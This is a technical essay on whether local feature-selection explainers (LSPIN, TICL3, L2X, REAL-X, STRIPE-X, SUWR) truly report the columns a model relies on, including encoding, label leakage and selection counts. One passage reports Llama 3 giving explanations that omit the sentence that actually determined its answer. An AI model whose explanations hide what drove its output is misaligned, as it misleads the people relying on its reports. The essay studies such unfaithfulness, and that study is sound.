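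The same thing can happen in the five-column example. Yang and colleagues drew group 1's values around 1 and group 2's values around −1 in all five columns. The best way to tell the groups apart is to add up the five values and check whether the total is positive. If a row has 0.4 in every column, the total is 2, so an ideal gating network opens the first three gates, and the prediction is −0.6. Changing x₄, whose gate is closed, from 0.4 to −2 lowers the total to −0.4. The gating network then opens the last three gates instead, and the prediction becomes −3.0.

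A smaller change to x₄, from 0.4 to 0.1, would not have changed the gates or the prediction. A closed column has no effect as long as every gate stays at exactly 0 or 1. In Yang and colleagues' synthetic tests, more than 96% of the gates were at one of those two values, so the report is usually right about small changes. But reliance also includes how the model responds to large changes, and a column such as employment status can't change by a small amount.

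Yang and colleagues' result on E4 implies that closed columns affect their trained models, though they didn't test this. LSPIN scored 0.96 there, so it nearly always opened x₁ and x₂ in the first group and x₃ and x₄ in the second. To do this, the gating network had to tell the groups apart, and only those four columns differ between them. Each of the four has a closed gate in one of the groups. If the network used x₁, for example, a large enough change to x₁ would make it open the first group's gates in some rows of the second group. A model can therefore get a perfect score on E4 only by relying, in some rows, on a column it doesn't report. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) reused the task in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* and noticed a related problem with its answer key: columns outside the key still help to predict the label because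 they reveal the group.

LSPIN sometimes selects the column that determines which rule applies. On E1, where that column is X11, it fully opened about four gates per row. This matches the average number of relevant features when X11 is included, so LSPIN probably opened X11 in most rows. Training doesn't require it to do so, since each open gate adds a penalty of λ and the predictor can often infer the rule from which columns are set to zero.

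The non-linear LSPIN's result on TOX-171 is harder to explain without steering. It reached 90.3% accuracy over four classes with a median of one column per row. A single number provides very little information for separating four classes, but the gating network read all 5,748 columns before picking one, and its choice probably explains part of the accuracy. In the extreme case, the choice alone reveals the label, which Jethani and colleagues call encoding. Yang and colleagues suspect TabNet of this because it classified handwritten digits with 96.8% accuracy while selecting several blank pixels.

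The same caution applies to medical uses. When Yang and colleagues used a version of LLSPIN to predict the survival of breast cancer patients, it selected age and tumour size for 57.2% of them, and only a lymph-node measure for 1.2%. They argue that knowing which variables affect each patient's outcome can improve personalised treatment. For the 1.2%, age didn't enter the final sum, but the gating network read it and might have selected different columns if the age had been different.

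A single decision tree selects features differently. It tests one column at a time, and the result of each test determines which column comes next. The columns on a row's path are a complete report of the features used, because changing any other column doesn't affect the tests on the path or the prediction. TabNet comes closer to this than LSPIN does, since each later mask depends on what the earlier masks let through. But for the first mask to differ between rows, TabNet has to compute it from the unmasked row.

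In *ProtoGate*, Jiang, Margeloiu and colleagues (2024) criticise TabNet, LSPIN and LLSPIN for training the selector and the predictor together, because the predictor can then learn to make accurate predictions from badly chosen columns. ProtoGate replaces the predictor with a nearest-neighbour rule, which has nothing to train and so cannot adapt to poor selections. It masks the new row and all the training rows, finds the training rows closest to the new one, and predicts their most common class. But its gating network also takes the whole row as input, and training rewards masks that bring rows of the same class together, so a column with a closed gate can still affect the prediction.

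### TICL3: a linear rule for each row

A built-in report describes only the model that produces it, so anyone who wants the report must also accept that model's predictions. TabNet's predictions can be much less accurate than those of other models. Naor and Lindenbaum (2025), in *Hybrid Autoencoders for Tabular Data*, compared models on 19 classification datasets with 400 labelled rows each. TabNet was less accurate than XGBoost on at least eight of them, including one where TabNet scored 59% and XGBoost 94%.

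Tabular foundation models are now the strongest predictors on small and medium-sized tables. *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks* (Nakerst, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) explains how they work. A developer trains a large neural network once, on a huge number of artificial tables. To use it on a new table, an analyst gives it the labelled rows as context, together with the rows that need a prediction. The network then returns the predictions in a single pass without changing its weights, a process called in-context learning.

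Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes one of these networks. It first compresses each row into a single vector, which mixes all the columns together. To classify a new row, it compares that vector with the vectors of the labelled rows and computes

p = Σ_n α_n · y_n

where y_n is the label of row n and the weights α_n, which add up to one, are larger for more similar rows. (TabPFN-3 averages several such sums.) The weights show which labelled rows counted most towards the prediction, but not which columns made those rows similar.

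TICL3, the method of Eisenberg and colleagues, uses a foundation model called TabICLv2 to construct a linear rule for each row. It works as follows:

1. Divide the training rows into five parts. For each part, give TabICLv2 the other four as context, and record its predicted probabilities and its internal vector for every row.
2. Fit one linear model to those predicted probabilities across the whole table. This is the shared rule. The fitting method, ElasticNet, penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero.
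3. For a new row, find the 400 training rows whose internal vectors are most similar to its own, and give the closest ones the most weight.
4. On those 400 rows, fit a second linear model to the errors of the shared rule, meaning the differences between TabICLv2's predictions and the shared rule's. This is the local correction.
5. Add the two sets of coefficients together, and apply the combined rule to the new row.

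The result is a score for each class, which TICL3 clips to between 0 and 1 and rescales into probabilities. A column's contribution to a score is its combined coefficient times the difference between its value and the column's average. These contributions plus a baseline equal the score exactly. The foundation model supplies the targets and chooses the similar rows, but the linear rule makes the final prediction. Eisenberg and colleagues contrast this with ShapPFN, another recent design, whose prediction is also a sum of one contribution per column. In ShapPFN a transformer network computes each contribution, so a reader can confirm that the contributions add up to the prediction but can't trace how the network produced them.

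TICL3 is only slightly less accurate than TabICLv2. Eisenberg and colleagues ran 386 evaluations, each on one dataset from one of four benchmark collections. TICL3 was 1.1 percentage points behind TabICLv2 on average, with the gap ranging from 0.3 points in one collection to 1.6 in another. It beat CatBoost, a strong gradient-boosted tree model, in 266 of the evaluations. They used at most 1,600 training rows per dataset, so these results are weak evidence about large tables, where tree models have more data to learn from.

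Part of that accuracy depends on the choice of similar rows. On ten of the datasets, the shared rule alone was right 76.1% of the time, and adding the local correction raised this to 89.9%. The contributions don't show how the columns influenced that choice. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that a column with a coefficient of zero may still affect the prediction, because it can change which rows TICL3 retrieves and which coefficients it then fits. LSPIN has the same gap, with a gating network in place of the search for similar rows.

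The baseline makes the gap easy to miss. Suppose the shared rule gives a loan applicant a default score of 0.2, and TabICLv2's predictions for the 400 similar applicants average 0.3 higher than the shared rule's. If the local coefficients are all zero, TICL3 still adds the 0.3 as a constant, raising the score to 0.5. The increase goes into the baseline, so no column gets credit for it, even though it depends on the 400 similar applicants, whom TICL3 found using this applicant's columns.

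A faster variant of TICL3 fits local linear models in advance around a set of typical rows, then blends them for each new row according to similarity. It was almost as accurate as the main version, with 85.5% against 85.6% in one of the collections. But on real data, the blended coefficients for the predicted class were all zero in 43.8% of cases, so a model designed to be interpretable showed no contribution from any column. The predictions still varied from row to row because the blend of the local models' constants depended on similarity. Eisenberg and colleagues therefore treat the variant as a way to save time and don't recommend it as equal to the main version for explanations.

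### Which columns reach TabPFN-3?

When a table is wide, some runs of a foundation model may never receive a given column. By default, TabPFN-3 predicts with an ensemble of eight runs of the same network, each on a differently prepared version of the table with at most 200 columns. According to Nakerst and colleagues, the software shuffles the columns once and assigns them in turn, using every column once before repeating any.

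With 200 columns or fewer, every member can receive the whole table. With 1,600 columns, the eight members have exactly enough room for one copy of each, so each column goes to a single member and can directly influence only that member's share of the prediction. Chance has a greater effect on columns that matter only in combination. If X1 and X2 from Syn1 were two of 1,600 columns, for example, the probability of both going to the same member would be 199/1,599, or about 12%. Some members also receive extra columns that blend the original ones, which may reduce the effect. Still, whether TabPFN-3 relies on such a pair depends partly on the shuffle, and could change with a different random seed even for the same row and training data.

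For tables with more than 100,000 rows, Prior Labs replaced random sampling of columns with a ranking from a small tree model. The tree model is fitted to part of the data and ranks the columns by how well they separate the labels, and the ensemble members receive the highest-ranked ones. This is global feature selection, done before the foundation model makes any predictions.

Prior Labs also states that every column reaches at least one member, but this holds only up to 6,400 columns, because the ensemble grows with the width of the table only until it has 32 members. Nakerst and colleagues exceeded this limit by giving TabPFN-3 small colour photographs as rows of 12,288 pixel values, and 48% of those values reached no member. The model didn't use these columns at all, because the software left them out without reading the row.

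## Can the choice of features give away the prediction by itself?

A selector that reads the whole row can work out the prediction before it picks any columns, and its picks can then reveal that prediction. Puli and colleagues give a medical example in which a selector is supposed to explain why a patient seems to have pneumonia and not a common cold. It reads every symptom and lab result, then selects the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour if it isn't. Neither column has anything to do with pneumonia, but anyone who knows this rule and sees which column was selected can diagnose the patient as well as someone with the full record.

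The choice of features can give away the prediction through encoding, where the identity of the selected columns carries information about the label beyond what their values carry. L2X and INVASE train the selector and the predictor together, and the predictor's input shows which columns are hidden, either through the zeros in their place or through the mask itself. Training can therefore produce a code that nobody designed, if the code lowers the loss. If "height" were selected as part of such a code, a doctor who took it as a reason for the diagnosis would be misled.

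### One column can carry the whole answer

Jethani and colleagues prove that joint training favors selectors that encode the prediction in their choice of columns. In their first lemma, they assume that the row determines the label exactly, that there are at least as many columns as classes, and that each selected column increases the penalty. Under these assumptions, the optimal selector picks at most one column per row.

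The proof is a counting argument. With D columns, D different masks select exactly one column, so the selector can classify the row and use a different column to represent each class. The predictor only has to learn which column represents which class. Its predictions are then perfect, so selecting more columns would increase the loss without improving them. If a bank approves and declines loans by a fixed rule, an optimal pair of networks could select postcode for every refusal and no columns for every approval.

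When labels are noisy, the mask has to encode a probability instead of a class, which requires more possible masks. There are 821 ways to select at most two of forty columns, enough to encode the probability of default in steps of about 0.12 percentage points.

Jethani and colleagues looked for this behaviour on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images in which each image's 784 pixels are the features. For each method, they chose the setting that selected the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of that of a network that saw the whole image, which was 97.8% accurate. L2X selected only one pixel per image, and its predictor still classified 96.0% of the test images correctly. The brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits, so the predictor must have identified the digit from the pixel's position.

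### EVAL-X judges columns by their values

Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X to measure how much of a method's accuracy comes from a code. EVAL-X is a separate predictor trained without the selector's masks. For each training row, they toss a fair coin for every column, hide the columns that come up tails, and train the network to predict the label from the rest. The coin tosses don't depend on the row, so the pattern of hidden columns contains no information about the label, and the network has to use the values. With enough data and a flexible enough network, it learns F(y | x_S), the probability of each label given only the values in S, for every subset S of the columns. They then give it the columns that a selector picked and measure how well it predicts the label.

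On MNIST, the results were very different from the accuracy of each method's own predictor:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's 11.4% is barely better than guessing one of ten digits. As a control, Jethani and colleagues trained REAL-X's two networks jointly with the same optimiser and called the result BASE-X, so the gap between BASE-X and REAL-X comes from the joint training. For some digits, such as 1 and 7, BASE-X selected only a few pixels or none. INVASE's low score may have another cause. It selected much the same pixels for every digit, which looks more like poor training than a choice of pixels that gives away the prediction.

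L2X also failed on chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart. Its accuracy dropped from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% under EVAL-X, which is close to chance because about half of the X-rays showed the condition.

EVAL-X is also a learned model and can be wrong. On the benchmark with eleven columns, Jethani and colleagues checked it against 2,048 separate networks, one for each subset of columns. EVAL-X's AUC was at most 0.027 lower, and REAL-X ranked first under both evaluations. Wider inputs are harder because random masks rarely leave only a few features visible. Fair coin flips leave about 392 of the 784 pixels visible, so EVAL-X was never trained on a single pixel, and its 11.4% accuracy is an extrapolation. This hardly affects the conclusion about L2X, because no evaluator could reach 96% from the brightness of one pixel. It could matter for a table with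 forty columns, where fair coin flips leave four or fewer columns visible about once in ten million draws. Puli and colleagues train their evaluator on the masks that the selector actually produces, but pair them with rows at random, so the evaluator trains on small subsets without learning how the selection encodes the prediction.

### Why the controlling column disappears

Encoding can also be partial, where the mask carries the value of one column and the predictor reads the rest normally. Jethani and colleagues' second lemma covers labels generated by a tree. Some columns, the control-flow features, decide which branch a row follows, and each branch ends in a formula that uses its own set of columns. According to the lemma, an optimal, jointly trained selector leaves out the control-flow features.

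The proof compares a selector that picks every column on the row's path with one that picks only the columns in the final formula. No two formulas use the same set of columns, so the mask from the shorter selection identifies the branch. The predictor can therefore apply the right formula and predict equally well with either selector. The shorter selection has a smaller penalty, so it scores better overall.

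Jethani and colleagues imagine a model that predicts death among patients with chest pain. Heart imaging is the most useful evidence when troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful when troponin is normal. The selector would list one of the two images and leave out troponin, so a doctor would not learn that the troponin result had determined which image was listed.

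On the benchmark's switching datasets, a correct selection includes X11 in every row. These are the shares of rows in which each method selected it:

| Dataset | REAL-X | INVASE | L2X | BASE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn4 | 100% | 41.1% | 24.3% | 35.0% |
| Syn5 | 100% | 47.2% | 31.2% | 24.5% |
| Syn6 | 100% | 37.6% | 61.5% | 27.2% |

The lemma predicts 0% for the three jointly trained methods. Jethani and colleagues attribute the difference to incomplete training in INVASE and, in L2X, to a k large enough that including X11 has no downside.

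Ellinson and colleagues describe a more specific way for a switch to go missing, using the example of a café. Its profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate on cold days, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea on warm days. The selector can show the temperature on cold days and replace it with zero on warm days, and the predictor learns that zero means "warm". The temperature matters every day but appears only in the explanations for cold days. INVASE's rates of 38% to 47% are roughly what this encoding would produce, since X11 is equally likely to be positive or negative. Ellinson and colleagues also derive a lower bound on how often such a system can misidentify a switch, and the rate in their tests was often close to it.

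Such a large omission barely lowers predictive accuracy. On Syn4, INVASE omitted X11 in more than half of the rows, but its accuracy under EVAL-X was 66.8%, compared with 68.6% for REAL-X.

### Training the predictor separately

REAL-X trains its predictor the way EVAL-X is trained, on random masks only. The selector learns to pick columns that give the true label a high probability under this predictor, with a penalty λ for each column picked. The two networks can train at the same time or one after the other. Either way, the predictor never trains on the selector's choices, so it can't learn to infer the label from which columns the selector picks.

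Two radiologists also preferred REAL-X's selections when they ranked the methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X with 2.29 and L2X last with 3.57. This shows that REAL-X selected regions useful to a radiologist, but not that a particular model relied on them.

The tradeoff is that REAL-X makes more false selections. On Syn4, 10.7% of the columns it selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to the predictor's harder task of predicting well from random subsets of columns. With forty columns, a single network has to handle about a trillion possible subsets.

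Replacing hidden values with a constant makes the job even harder. *Explainability as statistical inference* cites theory showing that the best predictor for such inputs has sudden jumps, which neural networks approximate badly. Jethani and colleagues recommend a constant outside the normal range, which would in principle distinguish hidden values from real ones, although their experiments used zero. On Syn6, however, both the selections and the accuracy became much worse when the constant was outside the range from −1 to 1.

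If the predictor is inaccurate, the choice of features can again encode the prediction by accident. Puli and colleagues construct a case in which columns 1 and 4 are pure noise, but the predictor always outputs "yes" when given only column 1 and "no" when given only column 4. A selector with access to the whole row can get a perfect score by picking column 1 for every "yes" row and column 4 for every "no" row. This code comes from the predictor's errors, so it can arise even if the predictor never learned a code from the selector.

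### Filling in the hidden columns

The hidden values can also be replaced with plausible ones, so that the predictor can't easily tell which columns were hidden. *Explainability as statistical inference* draws several sets of values for the hidden columns, runs the predictor on each completed row and averages the results. The average approximates F(y | x_S) if the values are drawn from the correct distribution conditional on the visible columns. When the number of selected columns was close to the true number, this method found the relevant columns in Syn6 better than L2X's and REAL-X's ways of hiding values. But drawing from the correct distribution is easy in Syn6 because its columns are independent, whereas a real table needs a model of how its columns vary together.

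A test with images can show reliance on the mask. Each image has two panels in random order, one showing a handwritten digit and the other an item of clothing, and the label is the digit. The clothing panel has no information about the digit, so a selector that picks pixels there must be using their position as a signal. With about 10% of pixels selected, the method that filled in hidden pixels selected fewer from the clothing panel than the versions that replaced them with a constant, and its accuracy was still high.

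Hide&Seek, the newest of these methods, goes back to joint training but changes what the predictor sees. If m_j is the selector's weight for column j, the predictor receives

z_j = m_j · x_j + (1 − m_j) · x̂_j

where x_j is the row's real value and x̂_j is a random draw from that column's distribution. The predictor doesn't receive the weights. To detect a replaced value, it would have to learn which combinations of values occur in real rows and notice one that doesn't. That is much harder than learning what a zero means, but it isn't impossible. If a customer's January bill is 5,000 and the draw for February is 12, the mismatch suggests that one of them is fake. Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge that only draws that depend on the visible values guarantee that nothing leaks. They found no leakage in their experiments, including those with highly correlated columns.

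Even a selection that doesn't encode the prediction can explain very little. Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, show that an evenly spaced grid can hide 80% of an image's pixels and leave the prediction almost unchanged, because the visible pixels resemble their hidden neighbours. Their method therefore selects whole regions, such as an animal's head. This restricts the possible masks, but the method still replaces hidden regions with zeros, so the masks can still carry a signal about the prediction.

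### A definition of encoding

Puli and colleagues turned the idea of encoding into a precise condition. Let v be a set of columns, x_v the row's values in those columns, and E_v an indicator that equals 1 when the selector picks exactly v. A selector encodes if, for some selections that have a positive probability of occurring, the label y and E_v are dependent given x_v. In that case,

P(y | x_v, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v)

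The right-hand side is what someone can infer from the values alone, as if another person had picked the columns in advance. The left-hand side also uses the fact that this selector picked those columns for this row.

In the three-column table, the label equals a with probability 0.9 if c = 1, and equals b with probability 0.9 if c = 0. Suppose a selector shows only a when c = 1 and only b when c = 0, and a reader sees that a = 1. A reader who uses only this value doesn't know c. If c = 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.9, and if c = 0, the label depends on b and is 1 with probability 0.5, so the average is 0.7. But a reader who knows how the selector works can infer that c = 1, because otherwise the selector would have shown b. The probability that the label is 1 is then 0.9.

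A predictor trained jointly with this selector can also learn to use the 0.9. It would then predict as well as if it saw the whole row, even though the explanation would list one column and omit c. Adding c to every selection fixes the problem. The selector then shows a and c when c = 1, and b and c when c = 0. Because the predictor sees c, which determines the selected columns, the mask gives the predictor no extra information.

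A selector encodes only if the visible values don't fully determine its selection and the selection is informative about the label. A selector that always shows column a doesn't encode, because its choice never varies. Neither does one that picks columns according to a column of pure noise, because its choice is unrelated to the label.

Even so, a selector that doesn't encode can leave out a column the model relies on, as with the midlands applicant. The smallest sufficient subset is empty only in the midlands, so an empty selection reveals the applicant's region. Knowing the region is the midlands doesn't change the probability of default, which is 0.5 there and also 0.5 on average for everyone else, so the selector doesn't encode.

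### Which tests catch encoding?

Puli and colleagues distinguish two standards for a test that scores selectors. A test weakly detects encoding if no encoding selector can get the best possible score. It strongly detects encoding if every selector that doesn't encode scores higher than every selector that does. Weak detection is only useful when a selector can reach the best score, and a limit on the number of columns may prevent that.

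ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is a common test that doesn't meet even the weak standard. As Puli and colleagues describe it, ROAR hides the selected columns, trains a new model on the remaining ones, and gives a high score if that model predicts badly. The selector that shows a or b depending on c gets the best possible score, even though it never shows c. When c = 1, the new model gets b and c, and when c = 0, it gets a and c. Neither pair gives any information about the label, so the new model can do no better than guessing. Retraining on the selected columns instead doesn't help, as Jethani and colleagues explain, because the new model can learn what the masks encode.

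EVAL-X meets the weak standard when the score is the average log probability that the evaluator gives to the true label. The best possible score requires the selected values to give the same probabilities as the whole row, and Puli and colleagues prove that a selector that achieves this doesn't encode. But EVAL-X isn't a strong detector, as these scores for the three-column table show (higher is better):

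| What the selector shows | Does it encode? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X, α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, plus a or b depending on c | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| a or b, depending on c | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| always a | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| always c | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

If the selector may show only one column, the encoding selector has the highest EVAL-X score. This is a problem for REAL-X, which trains its selector to maximise essentially this score. Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one column on a five-column version of the table, with two noise columns. Its selections matched the encoding selector's on at least 80% of the inputs. They repeated the experiment on four-patch images, where a colour patch determines whether the label comes from the upper or the lower picture of a cat or dog. REAL-X showed the relevant picture and left out the colour in every case.

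Training the predictor separately stops the two networks from developing a code in which the choice of features signals the prediction, but it doesn't stop the selector from leaving out a control-flow feature when it can select only a few columns. A high penalty λ on selecting columns has the same effect as a strict limit. For the three-column table, showing a or b alone gives the lowest penalized loss for any λ between about 0.12 and 0.25. REAL-X's perfect record on X11 came from runs with λ between 0.05 and 0.1, and a higher λ might have spoiled it.

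Accuracy is a worse score than log probability for this purpose because it ignores confidence. In a row with c = 1, an evaluator given only a will predict that the label equals a. It is right 90% of the time, as it would be given the whole row, but its confidence is 0.7 when it should be 0.9. Puli and colleagues found that several encoding selectors matched the best possible score when measured by accuracy or AUC. Accuracy's insensitivity to confidence is also one reason INVASE lost so little accuracy by leaving out X11 in the switching benchmark.

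### STRIPE-X: a penalty for encoding

Puli and colleagues propose a test that subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · E[ I(E_v ; y | x_v) ]

I(E_v ; y | x_v) is the mutual information between the label and the selector's choice, given the visible values. The expectation averages it over the selections that occur, and this average is zero exactly when the selector doesn't encode. For the selector that shows a or b depending on c, the average is about 0.10. With α = 20, this lowers the selector's score from −0.44 to −2.48, well below the scores of the two constant selectors.

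To estimate the penalty, an analyst trains a classifier to guess from the visible values whether the selector picked exactly those columns, with and without the label as an extra input. If the label makes the guess more accurate, the selector's choice contains information about the label that the visible values don't.

STRIPE-X also gives a threshold below which a score indicates encoding. A selector that doesn't encode can't score below the average log probability obtained by predicting from label frequencies alone, which is −0.69 for two equally common labels. In the experiment with cats and dogs, three encoding selectors scored −0.87, −1.30 and −5.95, while one that always showed the same patch scored −0.61.

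A selector can score above the threshold and still encode. The proof that STRIPE-X is a strong detector lets α depend on the selector being tested, so no fixed value works for all of them. Suppose a selector picks c along with a or b in 99% of rows and omits c in the other 1%, chosen at random. It encodes in that 1%, but the average mutual information is less than 0.00001. With α = 20, its score is still about −0.33, better than either constant selector. A large α also magnifies estimation errors. At α = 20, an error of 0.02 in the estimated information changes the score by 0.4. STRIPE-X is therefore better at detecting heavy encoding than at confirming that a selector doesn't encode.

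STRIPE-X exposed encoding in explanations by Llama 3, a language model from Meta. Puli and colleagues wrote film reviews in which one adjective described the writer's day and another described the film. The last sentence of each review was either an instruction to swap the adjectives or one that left them unchanged. They asked the model to give the reviewer's opinion of the film and list all the words it had looked at. In more than 70% of cases, the model listed the correct adjective but not the final sentence that determined which adjective applied. The explanations had a STRIPE-X score of −2.78.

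### Choosing columns one at a time

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, place a stricter condition on the selector. Given the visible values, the mask must provide no further information about the label or the hidden values. They prove that a selector meets this condition exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the selected columns. The selector for the midlands applicant fails because whether it selects nothing depends on the value of the unselected column.

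Their example shows how much a mask can hide. A table has two independent columns of zeros and ones, and the label is their sum. Predicting the sum perfectly should take both columns. But a selector can show the first column when both are 1, show the second when exactly one of them is 1, and show nothing when both are 0:

| First column | Second column | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
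| 1 | 1 | first column = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | second column = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | second column = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

The selector shows only 0.75 columns per row on average, but every row produces a different display, so a predictor that uses the code recovers the label and both columns.

Oosterhuis and colleagues avoid this with SUWR ("sequential unmasking without reversion"), which starts with every column hidden. At each step, a network uses only the columns already selected to decide whether to stop or reveal more. It can't take back a selection. The first decision can't depend on the row, because nothing is visible yet. For the three-column table, SUWR could always reveal c first and then reveal a or b depending on c's value. If it could reveal only one column, its choice couldn't depend on the row, so it couldn't imitate the encoding selector.

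As with a single decision tree, changing a column that SUWR never revealed can't alter SUWR's choices or output, apart from any randomness in the choices. LSPIN and TabNet don't guarantee this. The guarantee covers only SUWR's own predictions, so if someone trains SUWR to imitate a bank's model, the bank's model may still rely on columns that SUWR never revealed.

Oosterhuis and colleagues conjecture that when every combination of values is possible, SUWR includes every selector that leaks nothing. If they are right, a selector that reads the whole row first avoids leaking only if the same selections could be made without doing so.

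### Label leakage: when the explainer sees the answer

The selectors discussed so far explain a row without being given its true label. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) study explanation methods that are given the label, and call the resulting problem label leakage. The name is confusing because Oosterhuis and colleagues use it for a mask that reveals the label, which is close to encoding, and Ellinson and colleagues call encoding "information leakage".

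Label leakage can easily happen with LIME and SHAP, because both explain one class at a time and someone has to choose the class. If an evaluator chooses the true label, the method can keep the columns that support it and hide those that don't. For example, in a row of the three-column table with a = 1 and c = 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.9. An explainer given the true label shows both columns if the label is 1. If the label is 0, it hides a and shows only c, which raises the apparent probability of the true label from 0.1 to 0.5. The average log loss is then 0.16, compared with 0.33 for the whole row, so the explanation seems to predict the label better than the full row it came from.

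Jethani and colleagues proved that, on average, the selected inputs can't predict the label better than the full input does if the method selects them using only the row. They then tested ten attribution methods on electrocardiograms, photographs of retinas and hospital discharge notes. When the class-specific methods used the true label, the top-ranked inputs from many of them appeared to predict better than the full input on all three datasets. Errors in the evaluator could explain some of this advantage. But for two methods that can't leak the label, the advantage was slight and appeared in only a few cases, so leakage probably explains most of it.

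Using the predicted class avoids label leakage, but the explanation can still make the prediction look too certain. Suppose a model gives a patient a 52% chance of dying, and the explanation highlights only the parts of the medical notes that point towards death. A doctor who reads only those parts would think the patient was in much greater danger. Jethani and colleagues propose SHAP-KL, which scores each column by how much closer it brings the probabilities of all the classes to those for the full input, so it should keep evidence on both sides. Methods of this kind had the best scores on the electrocardiograms and retinal photographs, but LIME and a version of SHAP that explained the predicted class did slightly better on the discharge notes.

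## What does counting how often each feature is selected show?

A selector returns a short list of columns for every row, so explaining 10,000 loan applications produces 10,000 lists. Nobody reads that many, and the usual summary is a count. The selection frequency of column j is the share of rows in which the selector picks it:

f_j = (number of rows whose selection includes column j) / n

where n is the number of rows explained. Readers often take a high frequency as a measure of how much the model depends on the column, or even as a clue to how the model reasons. A correct count supports much less than that.

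### Baseline and error

If the selector picks k columns in every row, the frequencies add up to k, because their sum is the average number of columns picked per row. With k = 4, the frequencies of a loan table's forty columns add up to 400%, so one column can't gain ten percentage points unless the others lose ten in total. Suppose a selector picks one column per applicant, and a recession triples the number of applicants with a past bankruptcy. The selector will pick bankruptcy more often and income less often, even though income's effect in the bank's model hasn't changed. When k isn't fixed, the frequencies still add up to the average number of columns picked per row, but that number depends on the penalty λ.

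A selector that picks k of d columns at random picks each one in k/d of the rows, or 10% for four of forty. For Yoon's heart-failure patients, INVASE's average selection frequency was 42.5%, so a column selected for 40% of them would be slightly below average. A frequency above k/d is little evidence that the model relies on a column, because a selector that ignores the row and always returns the same four arbitrary columns gives each of them a frequency of 100%.

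The usual standard error of a frequency is √(f(1 − f)/n), which is half a percentage point for a frequency of 50% over 10,000 rows. It estimates how much the frequency would vary if the same trained selector read other samples of 10,000 rows. But training is random too, since it depends on the starting weights, the order of the rows and, in many methods, random masks. Let p be the frequency that one trained selector would have over the whole population. Then

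variance of f = E[p(1 − p)]/n + Var(p)

where the expectation and the variance on the right are over repeated trainings. Explaining more rows shrinks only the first term. Suppose half of all training runs produce a selector that picks income for 50% of applicants, and the other half produce one that picks it for 10%. An analyst who trains once will report either 50%, give or take one point, or 10%, give or take 0.6 points. Each figure is precise, but only about one selector.

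The gap between the two tests of L2X on Syn1 suggests how large this problem can be. The true positive rate there is the average of the selection frequencies of X1 and X2. It was 100% in Yoon's test but 30% in the rerun by Ellinson and colleagues, and random picks would give 18%. The standard error for 10,000 rows is less than half a percentage point. Some of the gap may come from differences between the two implementations, but the standard error doesn't account for those either. The remedy is to retrain the selector several times and report the range of frequencies.

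### Counting in the three-column table

In the three-column table, the label follows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0. The encoding selector shows only the column that the label follows. Each case covers half of the rows, so this selector selects a, b and c in 50%, 50% and 0% of rows. A selector that returns the sufficient pair, {a, c} or {b, c}, selects them in 50%, 50% and 100% of rows.

A reader would conclude from the first set of counts that c is useless, and from the second that c matters twice as much as a. One way to check is to remove each column in turn and predict the label as well as possible from the other two. With all three columns, the best prediction is right 90% of the time.

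- Without c, the best prediction depends on whether a and b agree. They agree in half of the rows, and predicting their shared value is right 90% of the time. In the other half, either one could be the relevant column, so any guess is right 50% of the time. The overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.
- Without a, nothing changes in the rows with c = 0, where the accuracy is 90%. In the rows with c = 1, the label depends on the missing column, so the accuracy is 50%. The average is again 0.7.
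- Without b, the same argument applies with the two values of c swapped, and the accuracy is 0.7.

By this measure the three columns are equally important. A model that computes this rule also relies on them equally. Changing a alters its output when c = 1, changing b alters it when c = 0, and changing c alters it when a and b differ. Each of these conditions holds in half of the rows.

The sufficient pair isn't even unique. When a and b are equal, the pair {a, b} is also sufficient, because the relevant value is the same whatever c is. A selector could return {a, b} in those rows, and {a, c} or {b, c} in the rest. It would still find a smallest sufficient subset in every row, but its counts would be different again:

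| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency, encoding selector | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Frequency, selector that always includes c | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Frequency, selector that returns {a, b} when a = b | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Share of rows where changing the column changes the output | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Best accuracy without the column | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Comparing the counts with the random baseline makes them even more misleading. Picking two of the three columns at random would select each one 67% of the time. The selector that always includes c picks a and b less often than that, although removing either one lowers accuracy by 20 points.

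### What a count can support

Counts are good evidence that the selection varies between rows. If a trained selector is deterministic, any frequency strictly between 0% and 100% proves that its choice depends on the row. This variation doesn't imply that the model treats the rows differently. Suppose a model's risk score is x₁ + x₂, where the two columns are independent and have the same spread around zero. In a row with values 2.0 and 0.1, x₁ alone nearly determines the score, and in a row with values 0.1 and 2.0, x₂ does. An ideal selector limited to one column would pick whichever value is further from zero, so it would select each column in about 50% of rows even though the model applies the same formula to all of them.

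Counts can also show that selection differs between subgroups. Suppose a selector picks postcode for 30% of 1,000 applicants in one city and for 10% of 1,000 in another. The standard error of the difference is √(0.3 × 0.7/1,000 + 0.1 × 0.9/1,000), or 1.7 points, so the 20-point gap is too large to be explained by which applicants were sampled. Postcode may affect the model's output more in the first city, or another column, such as bankruptcy, may be selected instead of postcode more often in the second.

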